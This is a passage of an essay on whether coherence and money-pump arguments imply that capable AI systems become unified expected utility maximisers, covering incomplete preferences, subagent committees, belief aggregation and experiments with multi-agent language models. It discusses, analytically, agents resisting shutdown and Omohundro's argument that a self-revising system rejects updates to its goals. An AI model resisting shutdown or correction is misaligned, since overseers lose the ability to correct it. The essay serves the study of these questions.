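Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works on agents with foresight. The seller first offers to go away for $20. If the program refuses, the seller will offer to swap its cheap ticket for the fast one for free, and if it refuses that too, for the comfortable one, also for free. The program could keep its cheap ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers. But it foresees that it would accept the comfortable ticket at the end, so it would take the fast one, which it prefers, before that. If it doesn't pay the $20, it will therefore end up with the fast ticket. It would rather have the cheap ticket and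 be $20 poorer, so it pays the seller to keep the ticket it already has.

This argument assumes that what an agent should choose depends only on what it can still get, a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that a real agent could look at the whole series of offers, plan to refuse them all and stick to the plan. Separability does allow an agent to remember its plan, but the memory can't affect what it should choose. The objection is still fair, but it doesn't help the travel program much. Remembering its plan would protect the program only if it refused the comfortable ticket at the end despite preferring it.

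### From money pumps to utility maximisers

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes someone who wastes time on taxi rides because their preferences among cities are circular. To avoid the waste, the person needs consistent preferences, but they can prefer any of the cities. Yudkowsky presents this as one case of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all lead to the same core properties.

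Many writers on AI safety have inferred from this that capable agents will look like expected utility maximisers. They argue that an agent that doesn't act like one will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, and that a sufficiently capable agent won't do that. They often add that an expected utility maximiser is likely to gather resources and resist being shut down.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem supports the first step. Thornley examined the theorems that writers cite and found that none shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

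| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents that satisfy certain axioms act like expected utility maximisers | Any link between breaking an axiom and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
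| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | Only agents that maximise expected utility avoid dominated policies | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

In the comments, a critic replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds. If no series of switches that ends where it began would make the agent pay overall, then its preferences can't go in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles and assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. The critic agreed about what the cited theorems require and mainly objected to Thornley's narrow definition of a coherence theorem. The dispute that matters for AI is whether capable agents must have complete preferences.

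### Does an agent have to rank everything?

Thornley's case depends on the distinction between indifference and a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer either pile if someone adds a dollar to it. But someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. This is a preferential gap, which violates completeness. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Lederman (2023) quotes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

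Suppose an agent manages a company's database, which runs on a hosted plan that costs $100 a month (A). The agent could move the database to the company's own server (B), which is cheaper but more work, and it has no preference between the two. If the agent cancels the plan, it can get the plan back only for $110 a month (A−). The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but it still has no preference between B and A−. It might therefore swap A for B and then B for A−, which would leave the company paying $10 more a month for the same plan.

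These preferences permit the loss but don't force it, because the agent could just as well have kept the server. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss: never choose anything worse than an option you turned down earlier. After giving up the $100 plan, the agent may keep the server but may not take the $110 plan. The travel program could not avoid its loss without acting against a preference, but Thornley proves that an agent with transitive strict preferences can follow this rule without ever doing so, provided it knows what offers are coming and plans ahead.

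Gustafsson's strongest reply is a pump that forces an agent with gaps to pay. The agent holds the $100 plan, and a salesman makes up to four offers, each of which ends the bargaining if the agent accepts it:

1. The same plan for $110.
2. The same plan for $120.
3. The company's own server.
4. The same server with $10 a month in extra costs.

The agent can keep its $100 plan by refusing all four offers. Assume that it has no preference between any version of the plan and any version of the server. At the fourth offer, it would be choosing between the $100 plan and the costlier server, and might take either. It prefers neither to the ordinary server, and the costlier server is worse, so it would accept the ordinary server at the third offer. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between the $120 plan and the ordinary server, and again might take either. It prefers neither to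 the $110 plan, and the $120 plan is worse, so it accepts the $110 plan at the first offer. It ends up paying $10 more for the same plan.

This pump also depends on decision-tree separability. An agent that follows Thornley's rule would never accept the fourth offer after refusing the third, because the costlier server is worse than the ordinary one, so the chain of reasoning has no starting point. Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, which tells an agent to keep to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He admits that this rule would block the pump if rationality required agents to follow it, but he sees nothing irrational about deviating. By the fourth offer, he argues, the ordinary server is no longer available, and having refused it earlier should not affect the choice.

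He may be right about rationality, but the pressure claim is about what training, selection and redesign will produce. If these processes penalise losses, an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the penalty whether or not rationality requires the rule. The dispute also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the usual form of independence assume completeness.

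Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends Thornley's defence to cases with uncertainty. Under Petersen's rule, an agent picks a currently acceptable plan that was not strictly dominated earlier by another currently acceptable plan. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they would merely permit.

An agent that follows such a rule might still end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it could have gone to the water instead, and might next time. A commenter on Petersen's post replied that safety depends on what the agent actually does. Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build agents that don't care when people shut them down. If an agent settles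 on a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, the gaps may not help. Petersen answered that gaps were only one part of Thornley's proposal, and that further rules were needed to keep the agent from interfering with the shutdown button.

Giving up completeness also has a drawback. Lederman imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but can't rank some trades between them. Compared with keeping what they have, the consumer has no preference for or against trading two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades gains one apple and one orange on average, so the consumer would prefer it to not trading. But it seems odd to prefer the coin toss when neither of its results is preferable to not trading. Lederman proves that when preferences have enough gaps like these, ruling out such choices conflicts with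 independence. An agent with gaps may therefore have to accept the odd preference or give up independence as well as completeness.

### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two AI safety researchers, have argued that even if all capable agents act like expected utility maximisers, this would tell us very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. This agent maximises utility if it most wants a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump.

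We can describe any agent as maximising a utility function by giving a utility of one to whatever it does and zero to everything else. Gemini 3 Flash, which repeated the same four commands every turn in YC-Bench, perfectly maximises a function that rewards repeating those commands. So an agent that maximises some utility function could seek power, do nothing or go in circles.

The natural reply is that money-pump arguments concern agents trying to achieve things in the world, so we should describe such agents by the results they want. If the travel program's utility can depend only on the final ticket and the money left, buying the same ticket back for $60 is a loss under any utility function that values money. The prediction then follows from the theorem combined with this limit on utility. Bales suggests looking for such limits in how developers train AI systems, or in a tendency of successful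 agents to have simple goals. These are claims about particular systems and need their own evidence.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the arguments still imply some push towards goals. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend that designers aim instead for tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited area but don't add up to one utility function. A booking agent could rank flights consistently without having any view on how to run a hospital. It would avoid cyclic choices without having one set of goals across situations.

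### Is it worth avoiding exploitation?

Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every possible money pump. A weakness in an agent's preferences does harm only if events trigger it or someone exploits it. To run a pump on purpose, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the things the agent wants.

There are usually easier ways to exploit an agent than to target inconsistencies in its preferences. One is to lie to it. Dishonest clients in YC-Bench caused agents to lose money by misrepresenting how much work a job would take. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would have lost just as much if it believed them.

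Avoiding exploitation also takes effort that could go into learning more about finance or law instead. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, although the agent could distinguish fewer states or use an approximation. An AI system that designs its own successor may not want to repair its preferences in the successor. If the travel program's successor escapes the cycle by preferring cheap tickets to comfortable ones, it will pay to get tickets that the original program likes less.

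Suppose an agent loses $60 to a money pump once every thousand tasks. The expected loss is six cents per task, so a repair that costs ten cents per task would cost more than it saves. A limit on exchange fees in the harness might be cheaper, and would cap the loss without changing the agent's preferences.

Even an agent with complete preferences may have little reason to satisfy continuity. Someone who would pay a penny to avoid any risk of a catastrophe, however small, violates it. But they get a slightly lower risk in return, so paying isn't a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson concedes that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument.

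Bales nevertheless suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model AI behaviour. He concludes that optimisation will probably push AI systems towards something like expected utility maximisation, mostly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This conclusion supports only the weakest form of the pressure claim. It is about how consistent an agent's choices are, not whether its parts have merged.

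### What an agent with gaps has to remember

An agent that already holds something can protect itself without any record of its past by declining every swap unless it strictly prefers what is on offer. The database agent would then keep its $100 plan and never face the choice between the server and the $110 plan. It would also refuse all four of the salesman's offers.

This works because every swap the agent makes is an improvement. Suppose an offer it once declined were better than what it holds now. If its strict preferences are transitive, that offer would also have been better than what it held then, and the agent would have accepted it. The agent can therefore rely on its current holding instead of a record of past offers.

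An agent that follows the rule is protected against losses but can miss gains. For example, if switching to the server would lead the hosting company to offer the old plan for $90, an agent that declines the switch never gets the discount. Wentworth once defended an agent that never trades between two pizza toppings, but he later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. Petersen's results are a direct answer to their argument.

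Sometimes an agent can't keep its current situation and has to choose something new. Suppose the company has no database and needs one by tomorrow. The $100 plan is available only today, and tomorrow the choice will be between the $110 plan and the server. If the agent waits and a new session with no notes makes the decision, that session can't tell from the remaining options that the $110 plan is a mistake. If the agent chooses at random whenever it has no preference, it will wait half the time and pick the $110 plan in half of those cases, so it will overpay a quarter of the time.

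A cautious agent could prevent this by looking ahead and taking the $100 plan today. But Gustafsson describes a case in which caution isn't enough. Suppose the agent must choose today between two suppliers. Tomorrow, the first will offer the ordinary server or the $110 plan, and the second will offer the $100 plan or the costlier server. With either supplier, tomorrow's session might choose something the other supplier would have offered on better terms. The agent can rule this out by recording what it gave up.

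Thornley's and Petersen's rules both need information of this kind. The record can be short. If the agent has turned down two options and one was better than the other, it needs to remember only the better one, because anything worse than the worse option is also worse than the better one. A plan such as "choose the first supplier, then take the server" would also be enough.

An agent with a complete utility function doesn't need this record. Suppose it gives the $100 plan a utility of 10, the ordinary server 9.5, the $110 plan 9 and the costlier server 8.5. It can see that the first supplier leads to 9.5 and the second to 10, so it chooses the second. Tomorrow, a new session with the same utilities will take the $100 plan without knowing why the agent chose that supplier. The agent still needs facts about the world, including what it has already bought, but not a record of the options it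 turned down.

This holds only if utility depends on results. If it depends on whole histories, as in the objection from Shah and Ngo, the agent may need a record of the history to know what its options are worth. An agent with gaps in its preferences could also avoid keeping a record by adopting a fixed ranking for every case in which it has no preference. It would then choose as an agent with complete preferences would. This gives a designer some reason to fill the gaps, especially if the agent often loses its records.

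Keeping a record of rejected options is a very limited form of self-monitoring. It requires tracking what the agent turned down, but not how confident the agent is or whether its plan is working. The argument also doesn't require the record to be inside the agent. The record can be one line in a file, and the harness could apply the rule by removing any option worse than one on the list.

The theorems do not require anything of an agent's internal workings. As Bales points out, an agent can act as if it were maximising expected utility without calculating any utilities. An agent could also make each decision in a separate model call, with no memory of the others, and its choices would satisfy all four axioms if every call ranked its options using the same fixed table of utilities.

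## Can separate parts meet the coherence requirements without merging?

Coherence is easy to achieve when a system's parts share one table of utilities. It is harder when the parts have different goals or beliefs.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that changes what it has only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and will swap either of those for a pizza with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because one member would lose each time, so its preferences are incomplete.

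Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Suppose both members value money. If a series of swaps returned the committee to its original pizza with less money, both members would be worse off than at the start. At least one swap must then have made a member worse off, and that member would have vetoed it.

Majority voting gives no such protection. Suppose three members rank a traveller's tickets as follows:

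| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheap | Fast | Comfortable |
| B | Fast | Comfortable | Cheap |
| C | Comfortable | Cheap | Fast |

The members prefer cheap to fast, fast to comfortable, and comfortable to cheap, each by two votes to one. Although each member's own ranking is consistent, their votes produce the same cycle as the travel-booking program.

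Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The number of members it needs is the order dimension of the preferences. This is the smallest number of axes on which the options can be placed so that one option is better than another exactly when it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Each axis is one member's utility. An agent that wants both pepperoni and mushroom on its pizza, but won't trade one for the other, needs a committee of two. Plain pizza goes at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1). A single axis would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom or treat them as equals. If the agent also wants olives but won't trade any topping for another, the committee needs three members. An agent with complete preferences needs only one member.

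Order dimension measures the gaps in an agent's preferences, not how many parts it has. Three model calls that use the same table of utilities count as one member, and a single call that refuses certain trades may count as two. Wentworth's argument shows that separate parts with different aims can avoid cycles, but an agent can have gaps in its preferences without having separate parts.

His real-world example of such a system is a market. Traders make only exchanges that leave none of them worse off. The market's overall holdings depend on which traders are rich, and that depends on earlier trades. A market can therefore lack a single utility function without paying for a series of trades that returns it to where it started.

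### What members gain by giving up their vetoes

*Why Subagents?* leaves out uncertainty, under which vetoes become harmful. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members can do better by agreeing in advance to trades that one of them would otherwise veto.

Suppose a travel committee has two members, one who cares about speed and one who cares about cost. Tomorrow they will be offered either a faster flight or a cheaper one, with equal probability. The faster flight would give the speed member 3 units of value and take 1 from the cost member. The cheaper flight would give the cost member 3 and take 1 from the speed member. If each member can veto, the committee will refuse either offer and nobody will gain. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each will gain 1 unit on average. If both offers came at once, choosing by coin toss would give the same average.

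The agreement fills a gap in the committee's preferences. A simple rule that fits the agreement is to accept an offer whenever the members' gains and losses add up to more than zero. A committee that always follows this rule acts as if it had one utility function, the sum of its members' utility functions.

Such an agreement requires the members to foresee the offers and roughly agree on how likely they are. If each member thought that the offer it dislikes had a 90% chance, both would expect to lose 0.6 and neither would accept the deal. The promise also has to be binding, because once the fast flight is on offer, the cost member would gain by vetoing it. And the members have to be honest. If the cost member claimed that the fast flight would lose it 4 units instead of 1, the committee would refuse that flight but still accept the cheap one, and the cost member's average gain would rise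 from 1 to 1.5.

These conditions are easier to meet in software than among people. A harness can enforce a promise by removing the vetoes, and it can read the members' utilities if a designer has specified them as numbers. A more basic objection is that an agent with gaps may have no members to make an agreement. If a designer has programmed it to refuse certain swaps, no part of it is trying to negotiate a better deal.

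An agent can avoid the missed gain without filling every gap by following Petersen's rule. Of the four plans for tomorrow, refusing both offers is the only one that is worse for both members than some other plan. Accepting only the fast flight gives the speed member an average of 1.5 and the cost member −0.5, and accepting only the cheap flight reverses these averages. Neither plan is worse for both members than accepting both offers, so an agent that follows Petersen's rule may choose any plan except refusing both.

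Each of the three plans maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. For example, accepting only the fast flight is best if speed has more than three-quarters of the weight. But like Petersen's mule, the agent could choose differently next time. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen also considers agents that encounter options they didn't know existed. Following his rule can then make an agent act as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences, but he proves that others remain however many choices it faces.

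### How to add up what the members want

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 explains why weighted sums keep appearing. Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility and use the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every member likes one option at least as much as another, so does the group. The group's utility for an outcome o must then be

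U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o) + c

Here uᵢ is member i's utility function, wᵢ is a non-negative weight, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the group's choices. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the members have to bargain over them or have a designer choose them.

A group that follows this formula can't value fairness between its members for its own sake. Suppose two members each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If one has a larger weight, the group gives that member the whole cake. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all divisions, and it can't prefer tossing a coin for the cake to giving it to one of them, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes has the same expected utility as either.

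Harsanyi's result does not hold when the members have different beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adapts an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which two gentlemen consider a duel. Both value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. Each gives himself an 85% chance of winning. A duel is therefore worth 0.1 to the first and 0.85 to the second, so both prefer it to no duel, which is worth 0.

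If the group averages its members' utilities and probabilities, a win for the first gentleman is worth 0.5, a win for the second is worth −2, and each has a 50% chance. The duel is then worth −0.75, so the group rejects it. Both members still want it, but only because each expects the other to lose.

Changing the weights does not solve the general problem. Mongin proved that, under some technical assumptions, no group that maximises expected utility can fully respect its members' shared preferences unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Under weaker requirements of the same kind, one member can dictate the group's preferences. Gilboa and colleagues recover a weighted sum by requiring the group to respect shared preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice.

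Dietrich found that averaging probabilities also causes trouble when new information arrives, because the group's decision can depend on whether it averages before or after taking the information into account. Part of the second gentleman's confidence comes from his belief that he may have a better weapon. Suppose both men learn that he doesn't. If the group averages their original probabilities and then takes the news into account, it gives the first gentleman an 83% chance and favours the duel. If each man takes the news into account before the group averages, the figure is 72% and the group opposes the duel.

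A geometric average removes this dependence. The group raises each member's probabilities to a power that represents that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to one. Dietrich proves that, under some mild conditions, only this method combined with a weighted sum of utilities lets the group both maximise expected utility and learn consistently. If a team's agents learn things between meetings, the schedule of the meetings therefore need not affect the team's conclusions.

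Members with different beliefs can also gain by betting against each other. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an equal split.

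Critch and Russell prove that a robot cannot carry out this plan by waiting to see the cake and then maximising a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. It has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what it observes. If the two started with equal weights, a red cake leaves Alice with nine times Bob's weight. An agent that serves both of them as well as possible over many steps therefore has to keep a running score of how well each has predicted events. If the members state their predictions as numbers, a log and a few lines of arithmetic could keep this score.

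### Prices that don't add up

Suppose one component of a system sets a price of 0.6 on a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and another sets the same price on a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Neither component is inconsistent on its own, but a system that buys both tickets pays 1.2 for a certain return of 1.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied this problem in work for three workshops at ICML, a machine learning conference. The measure in that work is the distance between the components' combined prices and the nearest prices that obey the laws of probability. In the rain example, the nearest prices are 0.5 and 0.5, and the distance is

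√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

Multiplying this value, 0.14, by the square root of the number of prices gives an upper limit on the guaranteed loss that someone could impose on the system. With two prices, the limit is √2 × 0.14, or 0.2, which is exactly what the system loses.

Suppose each question has one component responsible for it and the system simply collects the answers. Kotawala proves that coherent components then guarantee a coherent system if and only if no rule links one component's questions to another's. For example, one component can estimate the probability of rain in Paris while another separately estimates the probability of a football result. But if one estimates the probability of rain and another the probability of no rain, both can be coherent while the system is not.

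To see how often this happens, Kotawala assigned related questions at random to four small or medium-sized language models. The software first corrected each model's own answers, so any remaining gap came from combining them. Across 1,876 combinations of questions and models, the results depended on how the questions were related:

- When exactly one of several outcomes would happen, 94% of the combinations had a gap.
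- When one question was the opposite of the other, 66% did.
- When one event would happen if either of two others did, 43% did.
- When one event would happen only if two others both did, 33% did.

In one case, four specialists each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest American AI IPO of 2026. Their probabilities added up to 250%.

More capable models still had gaps, but smaller ones. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the combinations in the first group had a gap, but the average size fell from 0.118 to 0.072. These percentages count even tiny gaps, and only 43% of the stronger panel's gaps were above 0.05. Using copies of one model also helped, but 22–60% of the average gap remained, depending on how the questions were related, so the habits that copies share aren't enough to make their separate answers fit together.

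Most of these tests simulated a system by assigning questions at random. In a more realistic test, a planner model chose a specialist for each outcome and wrote the specialist's instructions. The average gap was about half as large as with random assignment, but all 20 sets of answers still had a gap.

#### Which repairs work

Kotawala compared several repairs on questions with exactly one true outcome. The tests of search results and prompts used 30 sets of questions, and the others used 100.

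| Repair | Average gap | Sets with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each component search results | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each component about the other outcomes | 0.066 | 53% |
| Ask another language model to reconcile the answers | 0.028 | 15% |
| Move to the nearest coherent prices | Practically 0 | 0% |

Search results didn't help because each component still had no information about the others' answers. The language model that reconciled answers did much better, but it made 7 of the 100 sets worse.

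The last repair is a short calculation that takes about a millisecond. When exactly one of the outcomes will happen, it usually subtracts the same amount from each price, so the two rain prices both fall by 0.1. This also makes the prices more accurate, because the sum of the squared errors falls by 0.02 whatever the true chance of rain. However, the repaired prices can still be far from the truth. For example, a system that gives rain a 50% chance during a storm is still coherent.

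Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours the calculation, which receives an explicit list of how the questions are related, while the language models had to work this out from the text. A frontier reasoning model that could consult specialists and revise its answer managed to do so, leaving no gap in any of 200 trials. But it used nearly seven calls per question, while the calculation needed only the one call that produced each original answer.

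Nobody has a reliable way to produce the list from ordinary text. One agent might report that a product will launch in March and another that a supplier will deliver an essential part in April. These reports conflict because the launch depends on the delivery, and no calculation can resolve the conflict until something identifies that dependence.

How much a gap matters also depends on how the answers are used. Kotawala estimates that the repair would raise a bettor's returns by about 12% per bet on average if the bettor spread money in proportion to the system's prices. If the bettor already corrected incoherent prices before betting, the gain would be less than 1%. Repair would likewise add little for a team of agents whose reports go to a reader who notices contradictions.

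### Three modules vote on a release

Having every component answer every question might seem safer. Suppose a company releases software only if it is both tested and authorised, and three modules judge whether each condition holds.

| Module | Is it tested? | Is it authorised? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

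Each module is consistent, but the majority holds that the software meets both conditions and that the company should not release it. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent combination of views, treats all voters equally, and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

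The contradiction comes from turning the votes into a yes or no on each question. If the system averaged the modules' answers instead, it would give each condition a probability of two-thirds and the combination one-third, which is coherent. Kotawala notes that averages are always coherent when every component gives coherent answers to every question. But a system with ten components then needs ten times as many answers, and it can no longer give each component only the questions it specialises in.

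The company also has to decide whether to release the software, so an average isn't enough. If the modules voted only on the two conditions and the company applied the rule to the results, it would release the software. If they voted only on the release, it would hold the software back. Both procedures avoid the contradiction, but someone has to choose between them, preferably before anyone knows how the modules will vote.

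### Are all agents coalitions?

Ngo doubts that agents in general have to choose between staying divided and merging. In *Coalitional agency*, he proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. The agent's aim of making its goals more systematic has to bargain with its other aims. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't determine the result.

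On this view, a well-functioning agent is a successful coalition. A goal that gained influence early can keep it after other parts become much more capable, just as people may still honour promises they made when young. Ngo compares agents to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still shares power with them. He expects an agent to maximise one simple goal only if its drive to systematise has overwhelming bargaining power.

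Ngo calls this "speculative and vague" and raises several objections. A goal inside an AI system may not understand its situation at all. Training may change a system's goals without giving them a chance to bargain. The parts may also break their agreements, since no outside party enforces them. Ngo hopes that an agent would learn to keep its past promises because it wants its future self to keep the ones it makes now, but he has not shown that agents would do this.

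*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) makes part of the idea precise. It represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and assumes that the value of an outcome to a subagent is the logarithm of the probability the subagent gives it, so subagents prefer the outcomes they consider more likely. The paper then combines these distributions by geometric averaging and examines whether each subagent does better under the combined distribution than under its own.

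With only two possible outcomes, subagents with different beliefs can't all gain from combining them. If one gives rain 90% and the other 60%, the combination falls in between, which makes rain less likely than the first would like. With three outcomes, they can all gain, for example if one subagent gives the outcomes 90%, 9% and 1%, and the other gives them 90%, 1% and 9%. An equally weighted geometric average gives about 94%, 3% and 3%, and both gain because the outcome they both favour has become more likely. Ordinary averaging would leave that outcome at 90%, and Lee and colleagues prove that this method can never benefit some subagents without harming others.

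These results show that a combination can benefit all its parts without making them identical, although for some sets of parts no weighting would benefit them all. The results don't show that trained networks contain such parts, or that the parts would leave a combination that harmed them.

Ngo also warns that an organisation can become dysfunctional when every part has a say in every decision, and he suggests clear boundaries between the parts' responsibilities. Kotawala's theorem shows that such boundaries guarantee coherence only if no rule links questions on different sides of them. A coalition with linked responsibilities therefore needs some other way to keep its answers consistent.

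### Rules, reconciliation and mergers

A shared rule lets each part act separately without contradicting the others. For example, the component that prices "no rain" could always subtract the published price of rain from 1. The committee's veto and a common date format are also shared rules. No part has to monitor the whole system while it runs, but whoever writes the rules has to foresee where the parts could conflict. A common date format, for instance, won't prevent errors between two components that use different currencies.

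A final reconciling step lets the parts answer freely, then adjusts their answers before the system acts on them. This step needs all the linked answers, but not the parts' plans, progress or reasons. Kotawala's calculation shows that a fixed program can do the job if it has a list of the links. The reconciler is then an external check with a very narrow view of the system. If nobody has listed the links, it has to understand the work well enough to find them, which makes its job much more like a lead agent's. It also has to finish before the system acts, since adjusting the prices of two rain tickets doesn't help after the system has bought both.

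In a full merger, the parts adopt one utility function and one set of beliefs. A fixed utility function doesn't need a central monitor, because it can be a table that every model call reads. Keeping the beliefs the same is harder, because the parts go on learning different things. They have to pass on whatever affects one another's choices, as the two agents with separate coin tosses did. They can do this through messages or a common record. If the parts also have to honour bets with one another that reflect different starting beliefs, as Alice and Bob's did, every part needs the current weights. A harness could calculate them and add them to each prompt.

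## Does pressure for coherence produce unified goal-directed systems?

The coherence theorems give no more reason to merge a system's parts than to have them follow shared rules or reconcile their differences. If the parts of real systems merge, it will be because of how people train, sell and redesign those systems, or how the systems revise themselves.

### Where the pressure could come from

Training on long tasks is the most direct source of pressure for coherence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded choices more likely. If the reward comes only after hundreds of steps, a model that drifts from the task halfway through gets no reward, so training favours whatever keeps the model on task.

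A fixed goal in the weights could do that, but only if it suited every task. Developers train models on many tasks with different instructions, which rewards a model for adopting the goal in its prompt and dropping it when the prompt changes. A stable goal could still develop if all the tasks had something in common, such as a type of grader that the model could learn to satisfy.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) count an agent's way of acting as goal-directed if it looks more like the result of optimising for a sparse reward, which pays out in only a few situations, than of a less demanding process. Earning a sparse reward usually takes planning. In simulated worlds with ten states, the more goal-directed agents tended to keep more options open and to avoid actions that left them in the same state.

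Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some versions learned from every token of an answer and others from a single random token. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the two kinds apart, even after fine-tuning on a different set of problems. Sparse feedback therefore leaves a recognisable trace, but detecting it does not show that the model has a goal.

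The market is a second source of pressure. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only advise, partly because people are slow. If a job takes 100 actions of three seconds each, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the job takes 55 minutes instead of 5. Branwen also argues that agents can become more capable by learning which computations to run, which data to study and which experiments to try.

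This argument explains why customers will pay for systems that need less supervision, but not why such a system would have to be a single agent. Using several agents is often faster. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that working on subtasks in parallel can save a lot of time. Separate contexts can also help even when a single context window would be large enough, because long stretches of similar code confuse models.

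The redesigns at Cognition, Cursor and Anthropic are consistent with this. All three companies sought more coherent work by adding specialised parts, such as reviewers and planners. Dividing the work among more parts made the systems less unified, but planners and lead agents also made them more unified by concentrating the overview of the work in fewer agents.

The third source is self-revision. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that a system that can change its own design will judge each change by its current goals. It will see removing inconsistent preferences as an improvement if they make it waste resources. Once its goals are clear, it will try to protect them. For example, a booking program that values only low prices would reject an update that made it value comfort, because the updated program would buy more expensive tickets. Omohundro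 expects these tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them.

The two halves of this argument can conflict, because a system that protects its current goals may reject the repair, as in Bales's point about successors. Omohundro's argument also works best for a system that evaluates its whole design at once, whereas a system of separate parts can revise them one at a time. Nijkamp's research agents kept abandoning running jobs until a rule in the harness prevented it. The rule made the project more coherent without making the agents any less separate.

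### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. Each service does a bounded job with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. The collection can be as capable as a general agent because some services can build and test new ones for tasks that no existing service covers. Even improving AI becomes a set of bounded jobs, none of which requires a system with long-term goals of its own.

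The thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem looks a lot like this, except that it had a lead agent. Gwern's argument applies most strongly to that role, because an agent can choose and combine services minute by minute faster than a person can. Drexler's proposal allows for agents with bounded jobs, so the two writers disagree mainly about how much customers would lose by keeping every job bounded. A company would lose little if it wanted a single proof, but running its business indefinitely is an unbounded job for an AI system, whatever the system's internal structure.

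In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023) raises a different objection, doubting that training produces strongly coherent systems. Such systems choose whatever actions maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod suggests that intelligent systems instead have values that influence their decisions in particular contexts. This view comes from shard theory, which proposes that rewards strengthen the ways of thinking that led to them, and that these ways of thinking become active again in similar situations.

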